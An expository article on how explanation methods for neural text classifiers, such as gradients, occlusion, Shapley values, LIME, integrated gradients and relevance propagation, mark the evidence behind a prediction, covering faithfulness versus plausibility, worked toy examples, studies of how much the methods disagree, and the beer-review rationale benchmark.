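# How well explanation methods for text classifiers identify the evidence behind a prediction

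## What it means to identify the evidence behind a prediction

A text classifier is a model that takes a passage of text and returns a label or a number. Spam filters are text classifiers, and so are programs that predict the star rating of a product review, flag a comment as a personal attack, or predict from the facts of a case whether a court will find that someone's rights were violated. Most modern text classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. They compute an answer for each new text using millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, but they don't give reasons for the answer.

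Explanation methods are meant to explain a prediction by marking the words that produced it. A developer may want the marks to find out why a model fails, and someone disadvantaged by a prediction may want them to contest it. Both need the marks to be right, but researchers have meant several different things by "right".

### Scores, rationales and where they come from

Before a network can process a passage, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network then produces a score for each possible label. A sentiment classifier, for example, might produce one score for "positive" and one for "negative", which a standard formula converts into probabilities. A model that predicts a rating outputs the rating itself.

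An explanation always explains a specific number that the model computes. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, treats the classifier as the simple case because there is one prediction to explain, for instance through the log-probability of a class. A model that writes text is harder to explain because each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so "what explains the output?" becomes several questions.

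Explanations of classifiers come in two forms, attributions and rationales. An attribution method scores every token for its contribution to one output. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) note in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* that the same token can have a different score for each class. For example, "delicious" may raise the model's score for "positive" and lower its score for "negative". A rationale is a subset of the text, with no ranking of the words in it. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) said that a rationale should consist of short, coherent pieces of text and be sufficient, meaning that the model reaches nearly the same prediction from the rationale alone. Later work added that a rationale should be comprehensive, meaning that it leaves out no supporting evidence. In "delicious, and I will buy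 it again", the first word may be sufficient for a positive label, but a comprehensive rationale would also include "I will buy it again".

It is easy to turn scores into a rationale by keeping the *k* highest-scoring tokens. But as Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, a small *k* can miss evidence the model used, and a large *k* can hide that evidence among words that didn't affect the prediction.

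Explanation methods also differ in when they produce the explanation. A post-hoc method uses an outside procedure to compute the marks for a finished model that was trained without regard to explanation. A built-in explanation comes with the prediction, from a model whose design includes it. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey by Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), sorts methods partly by this distinction. The standard built-in example for text is Lei and colleagues' selector-predictor model, in which a selector picks a rationale and a predictor computes the output from that rationale alone. The two parts train together on the labels, with a penalty for long or scattered selections but no guidance on which words to choose. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) gives the usual reason for this design, that it is inherently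 difficult to explain a classifier after the fact if it wasn't built to be explained.

The design guarantees that words outside the rationale never reach the predictor, so they cannot influence that half of the system. It does not guarantee that the predictor uses the selected words in the way a reader would suppose. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe a selector that has in effect already chosen the label and transmits it through the pattern of its selections, for example by selecting from the beginning of the text for one label and from the end for another. To test whether patterns could carry such information, they trained a separate classifier to guess a model's decision from the positions of the selected words alone. On IMDB film reviews, where chance is 50%, it guessed the decisions of a model of Lei and colleagues'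 type 69% of the time. On a four-way news task, where chance is 25%, it reached 41%. These results show that the positions contained information about the decision, but they do not prove that the predictor used it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, conclude more generally that built-in interpretability is a claim to test by the same standards as any post-hoc method.

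### What the model used, what a person would cite, and what goes with the label

That last paper also established the terms for two properties that researchers had often confused. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. A third question, easily confused with both, is which parts of the text are statistically associated with the label, regardless of the model.

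The short beer review that Lei and colleagues use as their opening example shows how the three differ. The reviewer praises "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", notes the limited carbonation, and describes the aroma as "a nice blend of caramel and happiness bound together". The reviewer gives the beer five stars for look and four for smell.

A classifier could predict a beer's smell rating fairly well from remarks about colour, because reviewers who like a beer's look tend to like its smell too. If it relied only on those remarks, rewriting the aroma sentence would leave its prediction unchanged, while changing the ruby red to a murky brown would lower it. A faithful explanation of the four stars for smell would then have to mark the colour phrase, though almost any reader would call that a mistake. Marking "caramel and happiness" would satisfy the same reader but misdescribe how this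 model made its prediction. Both phrases are statistically connected to the rating, since praise of the colour and praise of the aroma each go with high smell ratings across the collection.

Lyu and colleagues observe that when an explanation marks words that look wrong, either the model works differently from a human reader or the explanation misrepresents the model. The first problem calls for a better model and the second for a better explanation method, but the marked words alone do not show which is needed. Lyu and colleagues also describe two extremes. A printout of all the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation but would convince nobody. Asking people which words they would rely on and presenting their answers as the model's reasons would give a perfectly plausible explanation that has nothing to do with the model.

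Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because anyone able to tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also exclude correct labels from such tests, because a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one. Evidence that explanations help people does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon work better with it because sensible-looking highlights would accompany the correct predictions, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the classifier reached its output. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation the worst case. For instance, a judge weighing a prediction of reoffending might take the stated reasons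 to be the real ones.

One proposal is to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may differ between models, tasks and kinds of input, instead of requiring it to be perfect. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails.

The gap between the two properties also appears in practice. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a classifier to predict from decisions of the European Court of Human Rights whether the court had found a violation, and extracted rationales with two post-hoc methods. The rationales scored well on faithfulness tests, which remove the rationales from the text or keep only the rationales, but they differed substantially from the reasons of legal experts. The classifier may rely on passages that a lawyer would skip.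 However, the faithfulness tests may have been too easy, and the comparison with experts covers only ten cases, so the result illustrates the gap better than it measures its usual size.

### Explaining a model and explaining a label

The statistical question deserves more care, because a feature can matter to a model without any connection to the label, and the reverse also happens. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a two-line example of a useful feature with no such connection. Let *Y* be the quantity to predict, let *X₂* be noise that is independent of *Y*, and let the other available feature be *X₁* = *Y* − *X₂*. The best model simply adds the two features:

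*X₁* + *X₂* = (*Y* − *X₂*) + *X₂* = *Y*

It gives *X₂* full weight, although *X₂* on its own carries no information about *Y*. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Suppose, for example, that reviewers who praise everything also use many exclamation marks. Exclamation marks might then be equally common in good and bad reviews, but a classifier could still use them to improve its predictions, by giving less weight to the enthusiastic adjectives around them.

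Haufe and colleagues report that many popular attribution methods give credit to suppressors. They conclude that a high score does not justify inferring that a word is associated with the label, though people constantly make this inference when they check the marked words against expert knowledge. One might reply that suppressors deserve the credit because the model's formula contains them. Haufe and colleagues respond that the final output in the example equals *Y* and is therefore statistically independent of *X₂*, so it is no longer obvious what "the model uses *X₂*" means. This is a difficulty for faithfulness that a definition in words does not settle.

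Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) describe the opposite case in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They trained a linear model on health survey data, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. They then divided the credit for its predictions using two versions of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among contributors. The version that breaks the correlations between features gave body mass index no credit, while the version that preserves them gave it some, because body mass index is correlated with features the model did include.

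Chen and colleagues consider neither answer an error, since the two versions serve different purposes. An applicant refused a loan wants to know about that bank's model. When Chen and colleagues reset applicants' features to average values in the order of the scores, the predicted risk of default fell much faster with the correlation-breaking version than with the other. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about any particular model. In a test where the response was simulated from 40 of 1,000 genes, the version that respects correlations recovered more of those 40.

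The statistical question also comes up in research on text. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) uses a separate, simple linear classifier to find the words that predict the label, then compares a language model's explanations with those words. The list describes the data set, and the language model may not have used any of the words on it.

### Measuring the overlap between two sets of words

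Once there is a reference set of words, comparing an explanation with it takes only counting. For example, annotators might mark 8 words of a review as the evidence for its label, and a method might mark 10, with 6 words in both sets.

| Measure | What it gives | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of the method's words that are in the reference | 6 / 10 | 0.60 |
| Recall | share of the reference words that the method found | 6 / 8 | 0.75 |
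| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) | 0.67 |
| Intersection over union | shared words as a share of all words in either set | 6 / (10 + 8 − 6) | 0.50 |

Precision and recall are each easy to inflate. Suppose a review has 100 words, eight of which are evidence. A method that marks every word gets a recall of 1.00 but a precision of only 0.08. A method that marks only one obvious evidence word gets a precision of 1.00 but a recall of only 0.125. F1 is low in both cases, at 0.15 for marking every word and 0.22 for marking one.

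Intersection over union comes from computer vision, where it compares boxes drawn around objects. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven data sets with human rationales, apply it to continuous stretches of text and count a predicted stretch as a match only if the value is above 0.5. If the 10 words and the 8 words above were each one stretch, they would narrowly fail to match. For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues vary the threshold across all its values instead of fixing a cut-off, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve.

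Nothing in this arithmetic determines whether it measures faithfulness or plausibility. That depends entirely on where the reference words came from.

### Three sources for a reference answer

Researchers need a reference even though they can inspect every weight of a network, because the calculation mixes the tokens together over many steps, and none of those steps produces a list of the words that mattered. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the decision process is not directly observable, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary from one task or model to another.

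Human marks are passages that annotators highlight as the evidence for a label. Researchers need them because only people can establish what a reader would accept as evidence. The marks measure plausibility, since annotators justify the true label and know nothing about the model, as Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) explain in *Teach Me to Explain*. Even as a measure of plausibility, they vary with the instructions annotators receive. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, compares two sentiment data sets. One asked annotators for the most important words that would tell someone to see a film, and the other asked for all words that reflect the sentiment. The same explanation could score quite differently on recall under the two instructions. Tan also cites a finding from psychology that people who can predict an outcome reliably often cannot explain it.

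The model's response to edits is the change in its output when an experimenter deletes, isolates or rewrites part of the text. It is needed because it provides evidence of the model's own behaviour, which human marks do not. The response can be hard to interpret. If either "delicious" or "excellent" is enough for a positive label, deleting one of them changes nothing, and a test based only on the first deletion will count as useless a word that the model used. Zhou and colleagues raise this difficulty.

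Planted evidence is a pattern that the experimenter inserts into the training texts and ties to the label. The experimenter first weakens the link between the label and everything else, so that a model can reach high accuracy only by using the pattern. Experimenters need planted evidence because it lets them know in advance what evidence an accurate model must use, but it makes the task somewhat artificial.

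## How attribution methods score the words of a text

The attribution methods commonly used to score tokens date from 2013 to 2017, and several were first developed to highlight parts of images. These methods often give the same token different scores for the same prediction. A classifier small enough to work out by hand shows why.

Imagine a sentiment classifier that reacts only to the words "not" and "good". Let *n* be 1 if the text contains "not" and 0 otherwise, let *g* do the same for "good", and let the score be

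*f* = 2*g* − 3*ng*

Suppose a classifier scores "not good" at −1, "good" alone at 2, "not" alone at 0, and a text with neither word at 0. An attribution method estimates how much of the −1 comes from each word.

### Slopes and deletions

The method that needs the least computation uses the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each input. Computing it takes a single backward pass through the network. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to rank the pixels of a photograph. They reasoned that the size of a weight in a linear model shows how much its input matters. A deep network is nonlinear, but near a given image it behaves approximately like a linear model whose weights are the gradient.

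Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied the idea to text. If *xᵢ* is the embedding of token *i*, that is, its list of numbers, the gradient-norm score is

*sᵢ* = ‖∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*‖

The gradient-norm score is large when a slight change to a token's embedding would change the output a lot. Because a norm is never negative, the score doesn't show whether the token counted for or against the label.

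Gradient times input keeps the sign:

*sᵢ* = (∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*) · *xᵢ*

Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, derived this product by treating each word as a switch that selects one embedding from a dictionary. The slope of the training loss with respect to the switch is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding. They used only the size of this slope, whereas later users generally take the slope of the class score and keep the sign. To test the idea, they extracted the highest-scoring fifth of the sentences from film reviews and gave them to a separate, simpler classifier. It labelled 82.8% of the extracts correctly, compared with 83.0% of the full reviews and 73.2% of extracts chosen at random. The selected sentences clearly contained evidence for the label, but because a different classifier labelled them, the result does not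 establish that the original network relied on them.

In the example, the slope for "good" is 2 − 3*n*, which is −1 when "not" is present, and the slope for "not" is −3*g*, which is −3 when "good" is present. Both inputs equal 1, so multiplying each slope by its input leaves it unchanged.

A gradient describes only how the output responds to very small changes in the input, so it can mislead. Li and colleagues gave a simple recurrent network the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The gradient put nearly all the weight on the second clause. Yet the network correctly rated the sentence as very negative and rated the second clause alone as positive, so it must have used "hate". *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes a related failure. Many networks contain units whose output and gradient are both zero when their input is negative.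 In the paper's example, two inputs of −1 switch off such a unit and lower the network's output from 0.5 to 0.1, but the gradient for both inputs is zero.

Occlusion avoids slopes altogether. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covered parts of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. The version for text, often called leave-one-out, removes one token at a time:

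*sᵢ* = *f*(text) − *f*(text without token *i*)

Erasure scores each token by removing it and subtracting the classifier's new score from the original. Researchers usually credit the method to Li, Monroe and Jurafsky's *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016). It needs one extra run of the classifier per token. For example, if a classifier gives "not good" a score of −1 and removing "good" changes the score to 0, "good" gets −1. If removing "not" changes the score from −1 to 2, "not" gets −3.

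Occlusion gives the same scores as the gradient here only because the formula is linear in each word taken separately. If the formula were *f* = 2*g* − 3*n*²*g* instead, all four texts would keep their old scores, since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0. Occlusion would still give "not" −3, but the gradient would give it −6. This is because the gradient depends on how the formula behaves when a word is slightly less than fully present, which never happens in a real text.

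Under either method, the scores in the original example add up to −4, although the prediction is −1. This happens because each word's score includes the full negative effect of combining the two words.

### Dividing up the prediction

The Shapley value, a rule Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint result, gives shares that add up to that result. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) describes a feature's value as its average impact over all possible orderings. The method adds words to an empty text one at a time and credits each word with the change in score it causes. "Good" adds 2 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes after "not", for an average of +0.5. "Not" adds 0 if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes second, for an average of −1.5. The two averages add up to −1, the difference in score between the full text and the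 empty one.

An exact calculation requires a lot of computation because it needs the classifier's output on every subset of the tokens, and a text of 20 tokens has more than a million subsets.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, settles for a sample. It makes many copies of the text with random sets of words hidden and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from the words left visible. In symbols, it chooses the scores *wᵢ* to minimise

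Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *w*₀ − Σ *wᵢzᵢ*]²

where *z* lists which words a copy contains and π(*z*) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. An extra penalty can keep the number of words in the explanation small.

The example has only four possible copies. If all four count equally, the fit gives "good" +0.5 and "not" −1.5, the same as the Shapley values. But the fitted line predicts −0.25 for "not good", where the classifier's output is −1, so the scores come from an approximation that is poor for the text being explained. Whether "good" gets a positive or negative score also depends on how much weight the fit gives to copies far from the original text. If the full text counts 1, the two single-word texts 0.5 each and the empty text 0.1, the scores become −0.4 for "good" and −2.4 for "not". Without the empty text, the fit reproduces the occlusion scores exactly.

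Lundberg and Lee connected the two approaches in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. They showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if a copy that keeps *k* of *M* words receives the weight

π = (*M* − 1) / [C(*M*, *k*) · *k* · (*M* − *k*)]

where C(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* words from *M*. The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full one, so the fitted line must pass through both. Equal weights gave the same answer in the two-word example by coincidence. If a classifier outputs 1 only when three particular words are all present, each word's Shapley value is 1/3, but an equally weighted fit gives each word 1/4. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* likewise found that LIME's usual weights divide such joint effects differently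 from the Shapley weights.

Integrated gradients reach a full division of the prediction from slopes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline input *b* that is meant to contain no information and move in a straight line to the real input *x*. They average the slope along the way and multiply it by the distance travelled:

*IGᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *bᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*b* + α(*x* − *b*))/∂*xᵢ* dα

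In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of steps. For text, the formula applies to every number in every embedding, and a token's score is the sum over its numbers (Liu and Avci, 2019, *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*). With a baseline of zero, the values for both words in the example rise together from 0 to 1, so *n* = *g* = α. The slope for "good" is 2 − 3α, which averages +0.5, and the slope for "not" is −3α, which averages −1.5.

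Sundararajan and colleagues argued for their method from axioms, conditions that any reasonable attribution should meet. One is that a feature that changes the prediction must not score zero, which rules out the plain gradient. Another is that two networks that compute the same function must get the same scores. They also claimed that their method was the only one to satisfy a certain set of conditions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to this claim, although other sets of axioms do single out the method. Like the gradient, however, the method depends on half-present words. With the altered formula 2*g* − 3*n*²*g*, integrated gradients change to +1 for "good" and −2 for "not", while the Shapley values do not change.

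| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum | Question it answers for "not good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −3 | −1 | −4 | How steeply does the score respond to a slight change in this word? |
| Occlusion | −3 | −1 | −4 | How did this word change the score, given the other word? |
| Shapley value | −1.5 | +0.5 | −1 | What does this word add on average if words arrive in random order? |
| Integrated gradients from zero | −1.5 | +0.5 | −1 | What does this word contribute as the whole text fades in? |
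| Equally weighted linear fit | −1.5 | +0.5 | −1 | What is this word's average effect across all four texts? |

All of these answers are valid. Occlusion is useful for choosing a single word to delete, and it correctly predicts that deleting "good" would raise the score. Accounting for the whole −1 requires shares that add up to it. But no list of one number per word can express the most important fact here, which is that "not" reverses "good".

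### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced for images, divides the prediction by following the network's own wiring. It starts with the output score and hands it back one layer at a time. Each unit *k* passes its relevance *Rₖ* to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

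*Rⱼ* = Σₖ (*xⱼwⱼₖ* / Σᵢ *xᵢwᵢₖ*) *Rₖ*

Here *xⱼ* is the output of unit *j* and *wⱼₖ* is the weight of its connection to unit *k*. If two units contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 8, they receive 6 and 2. The total relevance is meant to stay the same in every layer, so the token scores should add up to the prediction. When contributions nearly cancel, as with 3 and −2.99, the denominator is close to zero and the shares become very large. A common variant therefore adds a small number ε to the denominator, which loses a little relevance.

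*What is relevant in a text document?* applied the procedure to text classifiers, with a separate set of scores for each class. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that the procedure reduces to gradient times input in a piecewise linear network, provided the denominators include the constant terms. Their alternative, DeepLIFT, passes back each unit's difference from its value on a reference input. Its current version is in Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. In the network where both gradients were zero, DeepLIFT divides the fall from 0.5 to 0.1 between the two inputs, assigning them −0.13 and −0.27.

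Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model*, compared relevance propagation with signed gradients on Yelp reviews. They erased the embedding dimensions that each method scored highest. Erasing 50 dimensions left accuracy on positive reviews at 44.5% for relevance propagation, 98% for gradients and 99.5% for dimensions chosen at random. On negative reviews, accuracy stayed above 98% in all three cases. A damaged network may tend to predict "negative", which would hide any difference between the methods on those reviews.

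Relevance propagation needed new rules for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer updates each token by taking a weighted average over the other tokens, and it computes the weights, called attention weights, from the text. It also rescales each token's numbers using their mean and spread. Both steps multiply or divide one input-dependent quantity by another, but the original rule covers only sums with fixed weights. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted relevance propagation to transformers to measure the importance of attention heads, the parallel units that compute these averages, but did not trace relevance back to the words. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations applied relevance rules only inside the attention blocks.

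*Playing the network backward* (2026) describes the two main solutions. Conservative propagation (Ali et al., 2022) treats the attention weights and the rescaling factors as constants and sends relevance only through the quantities being averaged. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) also sends relevance through the calculation of the attention weights, so some reaches the tokens that determined where the model attended.

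A rule that treats attention weights as constants can miss a word that affects the prediction only by changing how the model uses other words. For example, the toy classifier's formula can be written as (2 − 3*n*) × *g*. If the bracket is treated as a constant, as conservative propagation treats an attention weight, the whole −1 goes to "good" and "not" receives nothing. If the −3 from the product is instead divided equally between its two factors, "good" gets +0.5 and "not" gets −1.5.

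Work on these rules continues. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that relevance should also flow to the signals that encode each token's position, which earlier rules ignored. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches rules to the elementary operations that software records while a network runs, so that a new architecture doesn't require a new implementation. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules to score tokens in models that process both images and text. Relevance propagation is attractive partly because it is fast, since a single backward pass scores every token. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) presents it as an alternative to deleting tokens one by one, but the two methods can give different scores. Some divergence is inevitable because relevance scores, unlike deletion scores, must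 add up to the prediction.

### Settings that change the scores

The same method can give different scores under different assumptions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of this kind rests on assumptions, and that researchers should report them alongside the scores. The assumptions they list include what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference the method compares the input with, and which altered inputs count as nearby.

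The absence of a word is hard to represent in text. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) lists the usual baselines for integrated gradients: a vector of zeros, the average embedding, or the embedding of a special token for padding, masked words or unknown words. A vector of zeros does not correspond to any word, and a mask token may never have appeared when the classifier was trained on its task. LIME and occlusion also require a choice between deleting a word and replacing it with a placeholder. These choices can change the scores considerably. In the toy example, if the baseline is "good" instead of the empty text, integrated gradients give "not" −3 and "good" 0, because only "not" differs between the baseline and the text.

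A second setting is whether to explain the logit, which is the raw score for a class, or the probability computed from it. With two classes and a single logit, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability. That factor is the same for every token, so gradients and gradient times input rank the words identically either way. Integrated gradients can rank them differently, because *p* varies along the path and gives some parts of it more weight. With more classes, even the plain gradient can rank them differently, since a word may raise the probability of one label by lowering the logit of another. Simonyan and colleagues preferred raw scores for this reason when they generated images typical of a class.

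A probability near 0 or 1 also changes little as the logit changes. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a probability computed from the sum of two inputs, each with a reference value of 0. If one input is 100 and the other is 0, the first gets a contribution of 0.5, the whole rise from 0.5 to 1. If both are 100, each gets 0.25. An input of 100 contributes 100 to the logit in both cases. In a review with many words of praise, each word can therefore get a small share of the probability even though it has a large effect on the logit.

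Gradient methods must also reduce the list of numbers they produce for each token to a single score. Take a token with the embedding (1, 2) and the gradient (3, −3). The gradient's sum of absolute values, or L1 norm, is 6, and its ordinary length, or L2 norm, is about 4.2. Its mean is 0, and its dot product with the embedding is −3. Depending on which score is used, the same token looks important, irrelevant, or like evidence against the label. Published work has used all four. In tests with planted words, Bastings and colleagues found the norms far more accurate than the mean for BERT, a widely used transformer.

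Readers want scores for words, but a transformer may split "undrinkable" into "un", "drink" and "able". If the three pieces score −2, +1 and −0.5, their sum is −1.5, their mean is −0.5, and the score with the largest absolute value is −2. Summing preserves the total for methods whose scores add up to the prediction. Summing norms, which are never negative, favours rare words because tokenisers split them into more pieces. Taking the mean disfavours them and can dilute the score of one decisive piece among several that contribute little. Occlusion and LIME can avoid the problem by hiding all the pieces of a word together, but the result need not equal any combination of the separate scores.

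### How far the methods disagree

Bastings and colleagues open with an example in which a BERT classifier is applied to a sentence from a film review containing the name "eastwood". The gradient norm ranked the name highest of all the tokens, gradient times input and LIME ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients ranked it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on actors' names would have found support for or against that suspicion, depending on the method.

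Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, measured how common such conflicts are. They trained two types of classifier, an LSTM (an older design that reads a text word by word) and DistilBERT (a small transformer), on two data sets of film reviews and three of sentence pairs. For 500 texts from each data set, they ranked the tokens with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of token pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

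The average τ between methods was 0.27. For the LSTM it was 0.43, so two methods ordered about 71% of pairs the same way. For DistilBERT it was 0.11, or about 55% of pairs, where random ordering would give 50%. On short film-review sentences, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had a τ of 0.87 with the LSTM and 0.05 with DistilBERT. Even the two versions of SHAP, which are supposed to estimate the same Shapley values, had a τ of only 0.04 on those sentences with DistilBERT. Differences in what the methods are meant to measure cannot explain that last figure. At least one of the two estimates must have been poor, or the two versions must have differed in what they counted as an absent word.

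The low averages, however, overstate how much the methods conflict in practice. Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, but in most texts only a few words matter and the order of the rest is close to arbitrary. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) objected to the measure for this reason. In a follow-up, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), Neely, Schouten and colleagues show a sentence with an average τ of 0.01, even though almost every method highlights the word "technically" and the visualizations look similar. But they also cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared only the highest-ranked features and still found considerable disagreement.

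Neely and colleagues were responding to the practice of judging explanations, particularly attention weights, by how well they agree with established attribution methods. Their results undermine this practice because the established methods hardly agree with one another. Agreement is weak evidence anyway, since methods that share a calculation also share its errors. For DistilBERT, agreement was highest between integrated gradients and the version of SHAP built on it, and between DeepLIFT and the version of SHAP built on DeepLIFT. The 2022 paper recommends instead checking whether explanations match human intuition for the task, which would test their plausibility but not show which of the rankings is faithful.

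### Preferences for certain words and positions

Some of the disagreement comes from systematic biases in the methods. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for these biases by training classifiers on sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas, with randomly assigned labels. As expected, the classifiers performed at about chance. No position or token was evidence for any label, so the highest-scoring token should have appeared at each position equally often.

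They tested six methods on BERT and on ModernBERT, a newer and somewhat larger model, and trained each model ten times from different random starting points. They measured preference by comparing the distribution of top-scoring tokens with an even distribution, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). On the strings of full stops and commas, the plain gradient had a position preference of 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, where it strongly favoured the first token. Integrated gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16, and LIME scored 0.23 and 0.07.

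Averaged over the methods, the newer ModernBERT had position preferences weaker than or equal to BERT's on all three artificial data sets, but stronger preferences for particular tokens. On sequences of about 18 different punctuation marks, for example, the position score fell from 0.30 for BERT to 0.06 for ModernBERT, while the token score rose from 0.19 to 0.29. The two standard deletion tests, which remove the top-scored token or keep only that token, gave values near zero for every method, so they did not detect the gradient method's bias.

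Kamp and colleagues reason that if these preferences came only from the model, every method would show the same ones. Since the methods differ on the same model, some must add preferences of their own. They also found that the method furthest from the others in position was always the furthest from an even distribution, and suggest that an outlying explanation is more likely to be wrong. The "not good" example is a reason to be cautious about that suggestion, because a model can be most sensitive to slight changes in its first token without basing its prediction on that token. In that case the gradient would accurately measure the model's sensitivity, which few users want to know.

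They repeated the test on real language, with classifiers that detect statements of cause and effect. Each text consisted of three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and appeared in all six possible orders, so the sentence with the strongest signal came first, second and third equally often. The classifiers scored above 0.98 on F1, and the preferences were much smaller than before. For BERT, the top token was somewhat too often in the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts. For ModernBERT on causal texts, the position preference was 0.11 with one version of SHAP and 0.01 with LIME. The choice of words still varied a good deal. LIME's top tokens for BERT were mostly causal verbs such as "produce" and "influence", while integrated gradients for ModernBERT also picked punctuation, determiners and topic words such as "climate" alongside causal verbs.

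## Beer reviews as a test of whether the right aspect is marked, 2012 to 2016

Comparing attribution methods with one another shows that they disagree, but determining which is right requires a reference from outside the methods. In 2016 Lei and colleagues used as their reference a collection of beer reviews in which people had labelled sentences by subject. Many later papers on rationales used the same reviews, so it matters how Lei and colleagues prepared the data and what they scored as correct.

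### The reviews and their labels

The reviews come from BeerAdvocate, a website where drinkers rate beers. Julian McAuley, Jure Leskovec and Dan Jurafsky introduced the collection in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* (2012). The collection holds 1,586,259 reviews of 66,051 beers by 33,387 users, written between January 1998 and November 2011, according to *Web data*, a page from the Stanford research group SNAP. The group no longer distributes the collection, at BeerAdvocate's request.

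Reviewers write free-text reviews, with a median length of 126 words, and give separate star ratings for five attributes, called aspects: appearance, smell, palate (how the beer feels in the mouth), taste and overall impression. A typical review covers several aspects in turn. One that Lei and colleagues reprint begins with the colour and the foam, moves on to "smells of coffee and roasted malt", then describes the taste and a "creamy smooth mouthfeel", and ends by calling the beer an OK porter.

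The reviews already included ratings, and McAuley and colleagues added evidence labels to about 1,000 reviews by marking each sentence with the aspect or aspects it discusses. Lei and colleagues kept 994 labelled reviews for testing.

### Why several ratings make a stricter test

When a film review has a single label, such as "positive", nearly every approving word in it could plausibly be the evidence for that label. An explanation that highlights "wonderful" and "superb" will therefore look right even if the classifier relied on something else.

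An explanation can fail in more ways on a beer review with five ratings. The text may praise the colour and taste but complain about the smell. An explanation of the smell rating should mark the complaint. If it marks the praise, it is clearly wrong, even though the praise is just as emotional. Explanations of different ratings should also mark different parts of the same text. A method that highlights strong adjectives wherever they occur would do badly on this test, though it would do well on the film review.

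The labels are also easier to agree on than most human annotations. Annotators may disagree about which words in a review are most important, but deciding whether a sentence is about smell is much simpler. Lei and colleagues acknowledged that it can be unclear what counts as a rationale, and chose the beer reviews because they leave little ambiguity.

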